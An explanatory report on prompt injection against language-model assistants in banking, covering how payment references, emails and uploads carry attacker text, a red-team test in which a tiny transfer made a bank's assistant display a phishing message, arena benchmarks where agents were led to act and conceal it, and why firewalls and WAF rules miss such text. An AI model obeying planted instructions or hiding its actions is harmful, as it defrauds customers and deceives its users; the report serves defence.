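# Prompt injection against cloud-hosted language models in finance: what network firewalls and prompt filters catch

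## How a bank's language-model application receives text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most current chatbots. The attacker gets text to the model that it follows instead of its developer's or user's instructions, without having to break into a computer. In *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, FINRA warns the US brokerage firms it oversees that the attacker misuses a system that already has legitimate access to the firm's data.

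Financial firms have long used network firewalls and web application firewalls (WAFs) to guard their traffic. A network firewall allows or blocks traffic by address, port, protocol and known attack patterns, while a WAF inspects web requests for known patterns of attack on web software. A newer control for language models, the interaction-layer filter ("filter" below), assesses the meaning of text going into or out of a model before passing it on. Which text reaches the model, and by what route, determines what each of these controls can catch.

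The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK finance, surveyed 196 firms for an October 2026 report, and 105 answered the full set of questions. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents, meaning language models that can call tools, for example to read an account or start a payment. Only 16% (about 17 firms) used agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for any of the most sensitive jobs, such as initiating payments or executing trades. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 74%, for AI-powered customer support, but that category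 is wider than agents and the count seems to include pilots.

### One question, step by step

A customer might open her bank's app and ask the assistant, "Show me my recent transactions." Blue41, a security company that tests and monitors such assistants, describes a typical architecture that includes the app, the assistant behind it, the bank's data sources, a language model, and sometimes tools.

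The app sends the question to the bank's server, which can identify the account because the customer has logged in. The server looks up the latest transactions in the bank's database and gives them to the model along with the question. Supplying the model with outside information in this way is called retrieval. Without it, the model would have no information about this customer's account, which was not in its training data, but it might answer anyway. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and remedies by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, includes a similar hypothetical case in which a customer asks a chatbot for her last five transactions and it invents a payment to an online merchant that does not exist. Retrieval makes such inventions rarer, though FINOS warns that it does not eliminate them.

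One of the records might read: 4 November, +£30.00, J. Patel, "thanks for dinner". The bank's systems produced the date and recorded the amount, and J. Patel typed "thanks for dinner".

Next the server assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It usually begins with the system prompt, the developer's instructions on what the assistant is for, what it may discuss and how it should behave. Customers typically cannot see this part. The retrieved records, the customer's question and any earlier exchanges in the conversation follow, in an order that varies between applications. The context window limits the length of this text, and FINOS notes that when retrieved documents exceed the limit, a caveat or a regulatory condition can be left out.

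The server sends the context over an encrypted connection to the model provider's API (application programming interface), the agreed format in which one program makes requests of another. At the provider's end, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then does one thing over and over. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

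P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the calculation again on n + 1 tokens. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The system prompt, the customer's question and J. Patel's three words are all among x₁ to xₙ. Developers can label the parts, but the labels also enter the calculation as tokens.

The model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same context can therefore produce different answers. This makes security testing harder, because an attack that fails once may work on the next try.

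The provider returns the answer as text. The bank's server passes it to the app, which shows the customer a summary of her spending under the bank's logo.

In some applications, the model can also reply with a request for action. The developer describes a set of tools in the context, and the model can respond with a short structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as a transfer of £50 from the current account to the holiday savings. Ordinary software on the bank's side reads the request and either carries it out or rejects it. The result goes back into the context, and the model runs again to produce either an answer or another request. This loop turns a chatbot into an agent. FINRA gives the example of an agent that reads an email, extracts the relevant data, queries internal databases and writes a full response with no person involved. Retrieval can work the same way,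 with the model requesting the transactions before it answers.

Real products differ in how much of this they do. Starling Bank's *Starling launches pioneering AI banking tool* (2025) describes Spending Intelligence, a feature that answers questions such as how much a customer spent on groceries last week. Google's Gemini model, running on Google Cloud, interprets the question, and Starling's own systems then analyse the transactions. In a strict version of this design, the model never needs to read a payment reference, so a stranger could not get text to it by sending money. It is unclear from Starling's announcement whether its version is this strict. The bank went further in March 2026 with Starling Assistant, also built on Gemini and Google Cloud. Its tasks include setting up savings goals with automatic transfers, organising bill payments and analysing a customer's transaction history,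 according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK*. Three weeks later, Revolut (2026) began to roll out its own in-app assistant, AIR.

### What the bank controls and what the provider controls

The bank, or a contractor it has chosen, runs the software for every step above except the token calculation, which happens in a cloud provider's data centre. FINOS says many firms accept this because the strongest models need large numbers of specialised processors, and because several of the leading models are proprietary, so a bank cannot install its own copy. The market is also concentrated. The three largest providers of model APIs accounted for 54% of the provider relationships reported by firms in the UK survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

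The bank decides what to send to the model and what to do with the reply, but it depends on the provider for everything in between. The provider may retrain the model, change the software that runs it, or edit its own hidden system prompt, which is used alongside the bank's. FINOS warns that providers can make such changes without telling their customers. A bank that tested its assistant against prompt injection in the spring may therefore be running a somewhat different model by the autumn, and its test results may no longer hold. Some providers let customers pin a model version, which helps, but the output still varies by chance.

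Firms also know less about third-party AI systems than about their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed internally, against 24% for third-party systems. The Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for the third-party systems that mattered most to them. FINRA observes that small firms typically buy a finished product and leave the security controls to its vendor, so they may not even write the system prompt.

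FINOS describes the relationship between a firm and an externally hosted model as a "two-way trust boundary". The firm sends account data to the provider and must rely on it to encrypt the data, keep it only for a limited time, and delete it. The firm also cannot assume that the text the model returns is safe, even when the question was harmless.

FINOS draws this boundary mainly to prevent leaks, and its chief worry is that a model might memorise one customer's details and repeat them to another. That danger is real where a provider trains its models on what users submit, as free services often do. It is smaller under the enterprise contracts a bank would normally sign, which typically offer private endpoints (connections reserved for the bank), encryption, and a promise not to train on the data. Starling, for instance, says that Spending Intelligence data stays within its own Google Cloud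 environment and that nobody uses it for training.

None of those terms affects prompt injection. A private, encrypted connection delivers J. Patel's words to the model exactly as he typed them. The replies that cross back over the boundary matter more here, because a reply shaped by an attacker comes from the same provider, over the same connection, as any other reply. In its reference architecture for such systems, FINOS therefore calls for checks both before and after the model runs.

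### Who can write to the context

The obvious source of text is the customer's question. An attack placed there is called direct injection, and it comes from a logged-in user whom the bank can identify. Indirect injection arrives in data that the application fetches, so its author may never have opened the app. Blue41 showed this was possible at a European bank, where a transfer of two euro cents was enough to carry an attacker's text into the assistant's context.

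According to Blue41, an assistant may read transaction descriptions, merchant data, support messages, uploaded documents, emails and customer-relations notes. Lending and insurance add other kinds of text.

| Text the application may fetch | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Payment reference or transaction description | Anyone able to send the customer money |
| Merchant name | The merchant, when it registers to take payments |
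| Email or support message | Anyone who has the address or can find the contact form |
| Uploaded statement, payslip or invoice | The person who uploads it, and anyone who created or altered the file earlier |
| Insurance claim and attachments | The claimant, and the garages, doctors or witnesses who supply documents |
| Third-party report, such as a credit file, valuation or news article | The organisation that compiles it and, less directly, the people and companies it covers |
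| Staff notes on a customer | Employees, who may paste in what the customer wrote |

An attacker can send an email for free and hide their identity. A bank transfer costs a cent or two and must come from an account, though the account may have been opened under a false or stolen identity. Planting words in a credit file is harder because an intermediary company decides what goes in, but a lender may be less suspicious of a credit file than of an email.

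In the transactions example, a stranger writes the text and the customer is harmed. But with a loan application or an insurance claim, the person who supplies the document may be the attacker, and the lender or insurer stands to lose. A rule that trusts whatever a logged-in customer uploads would protect against the stranger but not against a malicious applicant or claimant.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because a note that an employee saved in the bank's own system looks like internal data. Some of its sentences may have been copied from outside the bank. The same applies to a summary that one model writes from an email and another model reads a week later. It matters who wrote the text, but a database often records only who stored it.

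### Four measures of a defence

Tests of filters and of whole applications use a few standard measures. In an invented example, a filter checks 10,000 texts on their way to an assistant, and 100 of them are attacks.

| | Filter flags the text | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, here 90 of 189, or about 48%, so slightly more than half of the filter's alarms are false even though its false-positive rate is only 1%.

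Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts were attacks, the filter, with the same error rates, would catch 9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so precision would fall to roughly 8%. Attacks may well be rarer than that in a bank's everyday traffic but are often common in test collections, so a precision figure from a test does not carry over to a live service.

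Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, such as putting a false message on the customer's screen or transferring money out of her account. Suppose a filter with 90% recall flags 90 of 100 attacks, the bank blocks those 90, and the model acts on 4 of the 10 that pass. The attack success rate is then 4%. If the bank's server refused 3 of the 4 resulting actions, the rate would drop to 1%, but the filter's recall would still be 90%. Unlike recall, which measures only the filter, the attack success rate also depends on how the model responds and what the bank's software permits.

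## How injected text changes what a model does

### One sequence for instructions and data

For the customer's question about recent transactions, the model's next-token probability is

P(yₙ₊₁ | s, d, q, y₁, …, yₙ)

where s stands for the developer's system prompt, d for the retrieved records, q for the customer's question, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer so far. The developer means s to set the task and d to supply facts for it, but the calculation contains no such division. Any token in s, d or q can raise or lower the probability of any continuation. If a payment reference in d includes a sentence worded as an order, the most probable answer may be one that carries the order out. Developers train models to follow instructions, after all, and this sentence looks like one.

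Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a bank's website lets a customer search her payments by payee, and the program behind it pastes whatever she types into the middle of an SQL command. The database receives the command and her text as a single string. An attacker can type punctuation that ends the search term early, so that the database treats the rest of his text as part of the command. The altered command might return or delete other customers' payments.

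A parameterised query prevents it. The program sends the command with question marks in place of the user's text:

`SELECT * FROM payments WHERE account = ? AND payee = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command at this point. The search term arrives separately and fills a slot that can only hold a value, so the database only compares it with payee names, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C calls it dangerous to compare the two attacks. He had noticed that many web security specialists saw prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". FINOS draws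 the same contrast.

An equivalent slot in a model would have to let retrieved text inform the answer without changing the task, and nothing in current models guarantees that. A model has no separate stage that fixes the task before it receives the data. A database can also compare payee names without interpreting them, whereas an assistant summarising an email has to interpret it, including any requests it contains. If a landlord writes "please send the deposit by Friday", a good summary tells the customer so. The processing that lets the model report the request can also lead it to act on the request.

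David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged person tricks into using its access for them. J. Patel cannot read the customer's account, but the assistant can, and J. Patel can write to the assistant. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that no defence will ever stop prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries stopped SQL injection. This is a judgement about current models, and a different design could overturn it. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

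Even SQL injection, which can be fixed, took a long time to fix. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL but few had protection against these attacks. He fears that firms now adding language models to most of their software will also go through years of breaches.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Sources use different names for these attacks. FINOS treats direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) uses "prompt injection" only for text that a third party has planted, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls "agent hijacking". A bank has good reason to distinguish three types, because they have different victims.

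| | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The person using the application | Usually the firm, sometimes its other customers | Confidential information, or an action that the developer ruled out |
| Indirect injection | Anyone who can get text into the data the application fetches | Usually the person using the application; the lender or insurer if an applicant or claimant wrote the text | Passwords, account data, a payment or a favourable decision |
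| Jailbreak | The person using the application | The firm's reputation, or people whom the content helps to harm | Content that the developer has forbidden |

FINOS gives the example of a customer who manipulates an advisory chatbot into disclosing the firm's investment algorithms, or into recommending a product without first checking that it suits the customer. Both would be direct injections. FINOS also cites the chatbot of DPD, a delivery company, which gave offensive and sarcastic replies when a customer prompted it in unexpected ways. In this report's terms, that was closer to a jailbreak, because the customer only got the chatbot to say things DPD did not want it to say. The categories can overlap, because a user may need to override the developer's instructions to get forbidden content.

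When a loan applicant hides text in a payslip, the injection is indirect even though he is a logged-in user, because the text reaches the model inside a document that the application fetches. A check on what users type into the chat box would miss it.

The distinction between jailbreaks and injections also affects what a defence can look for. Jailbreaks are used to get content that is objectionable in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, but an injection may contain an ordinary request, such as one telling a payment agent to make a payment. An attacker's request for a payment differs from a customer's mainly in who made it.

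### Blue41's test on a European bank

Blue41 demonstrated an indirect injection from start to finish in a controlled test on an unnamed European bank's assistant. The tester sent a customer a small transfer with a crafted instruction in the description field. Blue41 gives the amount as €0.02 in its text and €0.01 in a caption on the same page. The tester used no malware, had no access to the customer's phone, and did nothing after sending the transfer.

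The injected instruction had no effect in the demonstration until the customer made a routine request to see recent transactions. The assistant retrieved the records, including the tester's, and passed them to the model, which followed the instruction in the description. Its answer contained a phishing message, which impersonates a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or similar details. The message appeared to come from the bank and asked the customer to log in again.

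The usual advice about phishing emails, to be wary of unknown senders, would not have helped here because the message appeared in the bank's own app, in the assistant's reply. Blue41 points out that such a message can also refer to the customer's real transactions, whereas the author of a phishing email usually knows little about the recipient.

The bank's guardrails did not stop the attack. According to Blue41, the description looked much like ordinary transaction data when read in isolation and had none of the stock phrases of a crude injection, which a guardrail catches with high confidence. It became harmful only after the assistant added it to the context and the model generated a reply from it.

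Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents and concludes in its account that guardrails need monitoring alongside them. It does not name the model or the guardrails, or say how many attempts the tester needed. The case shows that the attack was possible against at least one guarded assistant at a real bank, but it gives no basis for estimating how often the attack would work elsewhere. Blue41 and the bank discussed remedies, including keeping unneeded transaction fields out of the context and restricting links in the assistant's replies. They confirmed together that the measures the bank adopted had resolved the vulnerability.

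This assistant's output was a message, so the attacker would still have had to persuade the customer to respond. Blue41 notes that the danger grows when an assistant has tools, because an attacker may not need the customer's cooperation if the model can start a payment.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to be less likely to follow instructions that arrive as data, although they cannot give it a separate slot for data. The software that assembles the context usually labels each part by its source, such as system prompt, user message or tool result. During training, the developer gives the model many contexts in which a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave, and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to continue the user's task and less likely to follow the planted instruction. Researchers call the resulting ranking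 of sources an instruction hierarchy, with the system prompt normally at the top, the user below it and retrieved text at the bottom.

The training requires example attacks, which people write slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to produce them automatically. It learned by self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other. OpenAI also said that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones.

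Training makes a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but does not guarantee that it will ignore one in a text unlike those it was trained on. David C describes both training and labelling as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He still thinks labels are worth using, and cites Microsoft's finding that marking the data sections of a prompt makes injection harder.

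Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a test of whether models rank a user's instructions above a stranger's text. They reasoned that a model might refuse to leak a customer's data because it recognises the leak as harmful, even if it would obey the same stranger's text on another matter. Their attacks therefore requested harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. In one of their 100 scenarios, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record somebody's blood pressure and heart rate instead. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

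The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents that could try up to 320 texts in each scenario and revise them based on the results. When Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, was both attacker and target, the target resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the first 150 in 34% of scenarios and all 320 in 10%. Three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted all 320 attempts in 1% of scenarios.

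The quality of the attacker made a large difference. When the attacking agents ran on weaker models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted up to 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. A good score against last year's attacker may therefore not predict how well a model will resist a stronger one next year.

These figures are for models without the extra protections that Google normally adds to its own. The attacking agents also had detailed feedback that a stranger sending money to someone else's account would not have. But such a stranger might open an account at the same bank and see how the assistant responds there. Harmless goals probably also make the test harder for the model, since nothing in the request looks suspicious, though some financial fraud uses requests that look just as ordinary.

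*How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* states that system prompts alone cannot solve the problem and that no detector catches every attempt, so Google supplements training with fixed rules outside the model that limit which links it may open. Older results from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show the effects of the model and its safeguards separately. In web browsing tests with an adaptive attacker, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 without Anthropic's improved safeguards. With them, the rates dropped to 1.9% and 1.4%. Switching from Sonnet to Opus cut successful attacks by around two fifths, and adding the safeguards to Opus cut the remainder by more than four fifths.

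### Results from the Gray Swan arena

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and monitoring for AI agents, runs a public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

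In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for a user, and the participant could insert text in one place, such as the body of an email. To succeed, the participant generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and give a final reply that concealed it. In one scenario, the participant had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would see a normal-looking list of emails.

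Failed attacks may leave few traces as well. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across models by one measure and 15.4% by another. No model refused in more than 1.0% of runs. Models that resist an injection seem mostly to carry on with the task, so a bank that relies on refusals to detect attacks may never learn of the failed attempts.

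In the arena, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), with Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks on agents that call tools, the type closest to a bank's assistant, succeeded more often (4.82%) than attacks on agents that operate a computer screen (3.13%) or write code (2.51%).

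A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a weak correlation (r = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but very different attack success rates. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more. Meta's entry, SecAlign-70B, was trained specifically against prompt injection, but they count it among the open-weight models that were generally less robust. Injected texts that imitated the formatting and labels of a context were among the more effective against both Claude and GPT models.

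The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken the weak Qwen3 VL model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model a bank uses would therefore be better off preparing the text against the strongest one. A single template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

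Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. J. Patel would see neither the customer's question nor the rest of the context. But the rates average all attempts, including those by beginners and people trying out ideas, so a skilled attacker could do much better. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the more robust Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Sending one attack text to 10,000 customers at two cents a transfer would cost €200, although only customers who then asked the assistant about their transactions would be exposed.

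### Injection results for newer models

Those models date from 2025, and the contest has continued. Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now quote results from its tests in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures from it:

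| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.2%. If attempts were independent, each with chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives about 3.0% for p = 0.2% and k = 15. The measured 2.0% is lower, probably because attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. An earlier Gray Swan test shows the same pattern over more attempts. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists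 prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker a great deal, though less than they would if attempts were independent.

Results also depend on the agent's task and the software around it. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment, and 2.09% with safeguards. Anthropic found no successful attacks across 129 scenarios when Claude Opus 5 worked in a web browser, which led The Decoder to suggest in a headline that the model may have solved prompt injection there. Anthropic got this result in its own software, and a bank that uses the model through the API builds different software around it, so the bank cannot assume the same rate.

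According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, reported second-hand, and they are not comparable with those in the table above. The lower rate for indirect injections is still plausible, because a model can often simply refuse when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, but it has to keep using the document or record that contains an indirect injection.

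Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of its own tests, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A bank's choice of model could therefore change an attacker's success rate by a factor of about 40.

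Gemini 4 Argon appears in this tracker and in a Google DeepMind study by Kurakin and colleagues, where the attacking agents eventually succeeded in 34% of scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, so the difference in results has more than one cause. The attackers in the Google DeepMind study also had up to 320 attempts instead of 15, adapted each text to the model's responses, and asked for actions that did not look harmful. A bank that sees 2.3% in a table should check how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from them.

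## What network and web application firewalls inspect

A bank would depend less on its model's resistance to injection if the firewalls it already runs removed injected text on the way in. Suppose two logged-in customers each send the assistant a message. One types "Show me my recent transactions." The other is a fraudster who has opened a genuine account. He writes two polite sentences in plain English, telling the assistant to set aside its developer's rules and describe another customer's payments, which is a direct injection. In this invented example, the bank receives two very similar requests:

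| | Harmless question | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Home broadband connection | Home broadband connection |
| Port and protocol | 443, TCP | 443, TCP |
| Encryption | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 |
| Type of web request | POST to the assistant's address | POST to the assistant's address |
| Login session | Valid | Valid |
| Size of the body | 46 bytes | 212 bytes |
| Database commands or scripts in the body | None | None |

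The body is the part of a web request that carries the message. Only its wording and length differ between the two.

### Packet filters, intrusion detection and decryption

A packet filter is the simplest kind of network firewall. Networks carry traffic in small blocks called packets, and the filter reads each packet's header, which gives the source and destination addresses, the ports and the protocol. The bank might set the filter to accept TCP traffic to port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, unless the source address is on a blocklist. Both messages satisfy that rule. With this filter, the bank could stop the injection only by closing the port, which would also cut off the app.

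An intrusion detection system compares traffic with signatures of known attacks and raises an alarm when it finds a match. An intrusion prevention system also blocks the traffic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a network firewall that combines packet filtering with intrusion prevention and can block traffic that matches known signatures, contains specific content or follows unusual patterns. But the customer's phone has already encrypted the message with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web traffic. Without decrypting it, an intrusion system can read little beyond the addresses, the size and timing of the packets, and usually the name of the server. The injection is longer than the harmless question, but length isn't a reliable sign of an attack because legitimate messages, such as payment disputes, can be just as long.

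Some firewalls can decrypt traffic, inspect it and re-encrypt it before sending it on. To do this for incoming traffic, the firewall needs the private key and certificate for the bank's web address. It can then check the words the customer typed against its intrusion signatures. A typical signature describes a byte sequence that exploits a flaw in a particular version of some server software. Neither message contains such a sequence, so both pass again even after decryption.

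### What a web application firewall matches

A WAF inspects the request after decryption. With AWS's product, the service that ends the encrypted connection, such as a load balancer, passes the request to the WAF. AWS's reference design places the first WAF at the outer edge, ahead of the network firewall, but the order makes no difference to these two messages.

The WAF splits the request into its method, address, headers, cookies and body, and tests them against its rules. According to AWS, these rules typically target SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. Customers can add their own rules, for instance to block certain addresses.

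Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It works by adding up points. If rule i carries wᵢ points, and mᵢ is 1 when the rule matches the request and 0 when it does not, the request's score is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

The WAF blocks the request if its score, S, reaches a threshold, normally 5, and one match with a critical rule adds 5 points. A message that combined a stray quotation mark with database commands would probably match several rules. The harmless question and the injection should both score 0, because both are ordinary sentences.

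These rules make mistakes even against the attacks they target. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the rule set in ModSecurity, a widely used open-source WAF. The rule set blocked 113 of 117 web attacks (96.6% recall), but also 15 of 75 harmless requests (a 20% false-positive rate). In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), ModSecurity missed 109 of 901 SQL injections generated by an automated scanner (87.9% recall). Both tests used the rule set's default level, which is designed to keep false alarms low.

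Firewall rules are easier to write for SQL injection than for prompt injection, because an SQL injection has to contain something that the database will process as SQL, which limits the forms it can take. A language model accepts instructions in almost any wording and in many languages.

A bank could still write WAF rules to catch common prompt-injection phrases. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested eight such rules in front of a simple program standing in for a language-model application. The rules stopped every jailbreak and injection in a small initial set of attacks. On a larger set they blocked only 4 of 20, and when a language model reworded each of the 20 in five ways, they blocked 5 of the 100 new versions. Replacing the program with a real model did not change the number of attacks blocked. Maiorano worked alone with small samples, so these block rates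 may not carry over to commercial products. The drop from the first set to the second still suggests that a bank may overestimate its rules if it tests them on the examples it used to write them.

### How much of a request body a WAF reads

A WAF may not inspect the whole message. AWS's product inspects the first 8 KB of the body when it protects a load balancer, and the first 16 KB for several other services, a limit customers can raise to 64 KB. If the WAF allows the request, AWS forwards all of it, including the uninspected part. In AWS's example of an 8,500-byte body, the last 308 bytes are not inspected.

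Eight kilobytes is roughly 1,400 words of English, far more than most customers type into a chat box. An uploaded payslip or bank statement can easily be larger, and so can a request if the app resends the earlier conversation with each new question.

Administrators can close this gap by blocking oversized requests, and AWS supplies a ready-made rule that blocks those above 8 KB. However, a lender that accepts documents through the same address would have to exempt them from the rule, and AWS acknowledges that its WAF then cannot inspect their full contents. Microsoft's Azure WAF lets administrators set how much of a request body it inspects, and Microsoft's example uses 128 KB. In prevention mode, it blocks requests above the size limit. In detection mode, which only logs problems, it inspects the body up to the limit and ignores the rest.

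These limits matter a great deal for SQL injection, because they can keep the WAF from checking an attack against a rule that would have matched it. They matter less for prompt injection, because the WAF's usual rules would not flag a paragraph of English even if it inspected every byte of a long document.

### Private endpoints

On AWS, the bank's server can send the context to the model through a private endpoint inside the bank's section of the cloud. The server then needs no public internet address, and AWS encrypts the traffic with TLS 1.2 or later.

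A private endpoint also has an access policy, and AWS warns that the default one allows full access to its model service, Bedrock. A bank can write a narrower policy, such as one that allows only calls from the assistant's server to the model the bank has approved. That would help against an intruder who took over another machine on the bank's network and tried to use the model from there. The policy checks the caller and the requested operation. Both customers' messages satisfy it, because in each case the caller is the assistant's server and the operation is a request for an answer.

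### A payment reference arrives by another route

The direct injection passed through the WAF, where a better rule might have caught it. Now suppose that the attacker, J. Patel, enters his text as a payment reference at his own bank. That bank's WAF may inspect the text but is no more likely to block it than the WAF in the earlier example. His bank sends the payment through the interbank payment system. The customer's bank checks that the account exists and that the message has the right format, then credits the money and stores the reference in its database. The payment is valid, and processing it doesn't require checking how a language model would respond to the reference.

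Days later, the customer asks to see her recent transactions. The WAF inspects her question and correctly finds it harmless. The assistant's server then requests the records from the database over the bank's internal network. A firewall between the two machines would allow the connection, because the assistant needs it to answer such questions. The reference enters the model's context on the server, behind all the controls that inspect incoming web traffic.

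The next connection carries J. Patel's text from the bank to the model provider, a destination the bank has approved. A WAF that protects the bank's website does not normally inspect requests the bank sends to someone else's API. No inbound web request to the assistant contains the attack, so a better signature or a larger body limit on the customer-facing WAF would not catch it.

Similarly, a mail gateway may scan an email for spam and malware, and then the message sits in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of an email attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that ordinary email security would deliver the attacker's message because it contains only text and no malicious attachment.

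### What these controls do stop

A bank still needs these controls around a language-model application. Running a large model is expensive, so a flood of requests can leave a bank with a large bill and a slow service. AWS's *Network perimeter security protections for generative AI* gives unauthorised use, cost overruns and denial-of-service attacks as reasons to protect the network edge. Controls there can limit how many requests each address sends and drop traffic from addresses with a bad record. Banks can also block countries where they have no customers, though an attacker can get around this by routing traffic through a computer in a country that isn't blocked.

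Rate limits can also help against credential stuffing, in which criminals try usernames and passwords stolen from other websites. AWS says its WAF can block this, and that a separate monitoring service, GuardDuty, can detect the theft of cloud credentials. A criminal who gets into a customer's account can read her transactions without prompt injection, so stopping him at the login page removes a simpler route to the same data.

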